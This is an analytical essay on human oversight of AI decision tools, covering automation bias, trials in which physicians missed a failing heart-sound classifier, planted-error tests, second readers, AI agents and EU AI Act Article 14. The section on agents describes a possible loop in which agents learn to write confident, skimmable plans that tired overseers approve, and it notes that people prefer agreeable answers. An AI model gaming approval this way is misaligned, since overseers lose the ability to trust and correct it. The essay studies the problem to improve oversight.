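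This works only if alarms marked 82 per cent are right 82 times in 100. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias tends to increase when users aren't shown how confident the system is in each case, and also when the system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit on average from showing people the AI's confidence.

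An explanation can show that a system reached its answer for a bad reason. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of software that labels a video as containing a cat. If a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the label highlights the grass, the viewer has reason to distrust the label, although the video may still contain a cat.

Most of the evidence suggests that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias. Vered and others (2023) found that explanations did not consistently make people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to. Explanations also showed no clear benefit in Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment or in the study that recorded brain activity, both described earlier. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma point to signs that an explanation can give doctors a false sense of justification. Explanations probably help most when they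 point to something the operator can check.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that people record their own view before they see the system's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. At each visit, an intensive-care doctor could write down how likely she thinks circulatory failure is. If she has written 20 per cent and an alarm goes off an hour later with an estimate of 80, she has to ask what has changed or what she missed.

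*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026) reports a randomised trial of this remedy. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0.

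The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. In the last block the AI was always wrong and, by design, what the physicians heard did not match what they saw, yet they did not reliably overrule it. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly.

Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. In the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small, so chance may explain much of that gap, but the results give no evidence that deciding first improved performance.

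Neely reports that the researchers call their trial initial evidence. The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The abrupt failure makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a sudden collapse should be easier to notice than a slow decline.

The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians' accuracy of 58 per cent means that they rejected its answer more often than they accepted it. But most of them missed the pattern of errors, which is hard for one person to see. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the system. She will disagree with a system that is right 90 per cent of the time in 34 cases out of 100. If the system's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, she will disagree with it in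 46. Over 20 cases, that means about nine disagreements instead of seven, a difference she could not tell from chance. Over 1,000 cases, however, her hospital would see about 460 disagreements instead of 340.

A hospital can make this comparison only if its doctors record their answers before they see the system's. Deciding first may therefore help the hospital more than it helps the individual doctor. The paper on the trial also favours controls at the level of the organisation, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

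Planting errors is another way to find out whether people still notice them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that someone needs a break, different work or more training, and Neely proposes that organisations set thresholds at which the machine must hand over the decision. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. If ten reviewers together catch 160 of 200, the plausible range for the department is 74 to 85 per cent. The test will overstate detection if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, and someone has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient.

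Planted errors could also keep operators in practice. If a system errs once in a hundred cases, operators have few errors to find, and planting one more in every hundred cases would double the number.

### Time, second readers and accountability

Operators can use information that counts against a system only if they have time to look at it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four conditions for real oversight: time to assess the output, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

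Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe hiring managers who receive an automatic score for each recorded job interview. The managers are free to watch the recordings but rarely have time. If 60 applicants each record 20 minutes, watching everything would take 20 hours. If the employer set aside four hours for this, a manager could watch 12 recordings. Some should be from low-scoring applicants, because a manager who watches only the highest-scoring ones will never discover a good applicant whom the software rejected.

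Extra time alone may not be enough. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice led pathologists to abandon as many correct judgments without the countdown as with it. Employers can also undo the benefit of extra time by rewarding speed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

A second reader can make overruling safer. Two doctors can also exchange reasons and share responsibility, which is partly why Kempt and Nagel wanted doctors to consult a colleague when they disagree with an AI. We can extend the earlier calculations by adding a colleague who has the same ability as the operator and judges independently.

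| Who has to object before they overrule the system | Wrong recommendations they stop | Right recommendations they reject | Share of overrulings that are correct, if the system errs once in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Either of the two | 96% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both of them | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |

Requiring both the operator and a colleague to object lets more errors through but makes each overruling far easier to defend. It need not add much work, because the colleague reviews only the cases to which the operator objects, fewer than six in a hundred. But the gain depends on the colleague judging independently. She may agree because she knows the operator has already objected, or she may defer to the system for the same reasons that tempted the operator to defer. She may also be unavailable in an emergency.

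Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop their expertise by working with one another, and that AI outputs can look so certain that people stop asking colleagues for advice. If she is right, a hospital that buys a better AI system may have to set aside time for staff to consult each other, which they used to do unprompted.

The effect of accountability also depends on what operators are accountable for. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy than when they were accountable only for a separate tracking task or for nothing at all. This suggests that a radiologist who has to account only for the number of scans read per hour will check the software less carefully than one who has to account for missed tumours.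 Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 1989 study in which Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability can lead people to give irrelevant details too much weight.

### AI agents and the skills of their overseers

All these remedies assume that the system makes one recommendation at a time. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing its own tools and acting with little human direction. Its user often has to approve some of those steps, and so becomes its overseer as well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing away the abilities it requires.

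In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. AI agents add to the problem by producing plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. They also ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents have started to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

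Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make this worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next version on it. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce such plans, even if nobody intends it to.

Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop only as a potential one, and parts of their evidence are indirect. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill. They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that doesn't measure how well anyone catches an agent's mistakes. The evidence that people pay less attention as requests for approval pile up is more directly relevant, although some of it is self-reported by programmers.

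One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the task is running. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because training often relies on human approval, and people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers. This is a good reason to check approvals against an independent measure of quality, but it does not show that people will always need to oversee each decision. An agent could become so reliable that people's mistaken objections did more harm than its errors.

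Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and only five of the actions could cause lasting harm. An organisation could let the agent take the other 195 within fixed limits, have software check them, and show them to a person in batches. The overseer could then give each of the five proper attention. People could also alternate between assisted and unassisted work to keep up their skills. Mitchell and colleagues would monitor whether people spend less time on each review or disagree less often, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

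*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed, that an emergency stop may come too late, and that some actions are impossible to undo. Even where effective oversight is possible, it can require so many resources that it removes the benefit of using an agent.

### What Article 14 requires

European law turns some of these recommendations into duties. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give overseers the power to override the system and a way to stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 26 requires the organisation using the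 system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

These duties start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, until then, only contracts can settle whether operators have a real chance to step in.

Much as Rooksby proposed, the Act places the main duties on the provider and the organisation. Its weakness is that people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study by Wang and others in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper treats this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent.

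That figure is a share of errors, so it does not show whether the AI did more harm than good. If clinicians made 100 errors without AI and 50 with it, patients would be better off even if automation bias caused about 23 of the 50. The study also does not show that overseers with the training and authority that Article 26 requires would do as badly.

The Act also gives overseers the power to override a system without specifying when they should use it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma criticize oversight rules in general for this omission, because an operator who simply dislikes algorithms could use the power to reject good advice. But a law that covers everything from job applications to border control could hardly set a threshold for each decision. Hospitals and employers are better placed to write such guidance, since they can measure how often their own staff are right when they disagree with the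 system.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions that an employer could ask about hiring software, such as whether it offers several options instead of one, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether the judgment of people who disagree with the output feeds into later versions. An employer could answer yes to all of these and still have staff who accept every recommendation, which a test with planted errors would reveal.

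### The case for removing the operator

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization also recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). But AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review these outputs effectively and consistently. Banks cites research showing that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm.

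A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if the oversight doesn't work. Ben Green argued in 2022 that such rules can legitimise faulty government algorithms, because an agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the official who has the last word, then blame that official when something goes wrong. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

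The criticism is strong when operators could never have caught the errors, as with the Dutch officials who saw only the word "suspicious", but it is a weaker argument against having a rule at all. Without Article 14, a provider could sell the same system with no means of overriding it, and affected people would have one less ground for complaint.

A rival proposal is to use only systems that are safe without constant supervision. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument for medical AI that needs little oversight from clinicians. Such systems could reach patients who have no specialist nearby to supervise the AI. Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to adopt tests that measure how AI performs with minimal oversight. After approval, experts would check random samples of its work.

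The arithmetic supports Price in some cases. If a system errs in 10 of 1,000 cases, the operator in the earlier example catches eight errors but rejects about 50 good recommendations. Removing that operator improves the results unless an uncaught error is more than about six times as bad as rejecting good advice. Requiring two independent operators to object changes this result, because together they catch about six errors and reject only two or three good recommendations. Whether human review helps may therefore depend on how the hospital organises it as well as on how good the system is.

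Random checks cannot replace everything an operator does. They may eventually reveal that a system has become less accurate, but someone still has to notice a loose sensor in time to protect the patient it is attached to. Someone also has to ask patients what they want, however accurate the system's predictions are.

The original circulatory-failure alarm shows how the choice can differ within one system. Only about three in ten of its alarms were right, so no hospital should let it start dangerous drugs automatically. But a hospital could safely let it call a doctor to the bedside without approval, since a needless examination does little harm. Before automating the drugs as well, a hospital would have to compare the system alone with the system and a doctor together, under realistic time pressure. If neither proved safe enough, the hospital should not use the system for that decision.
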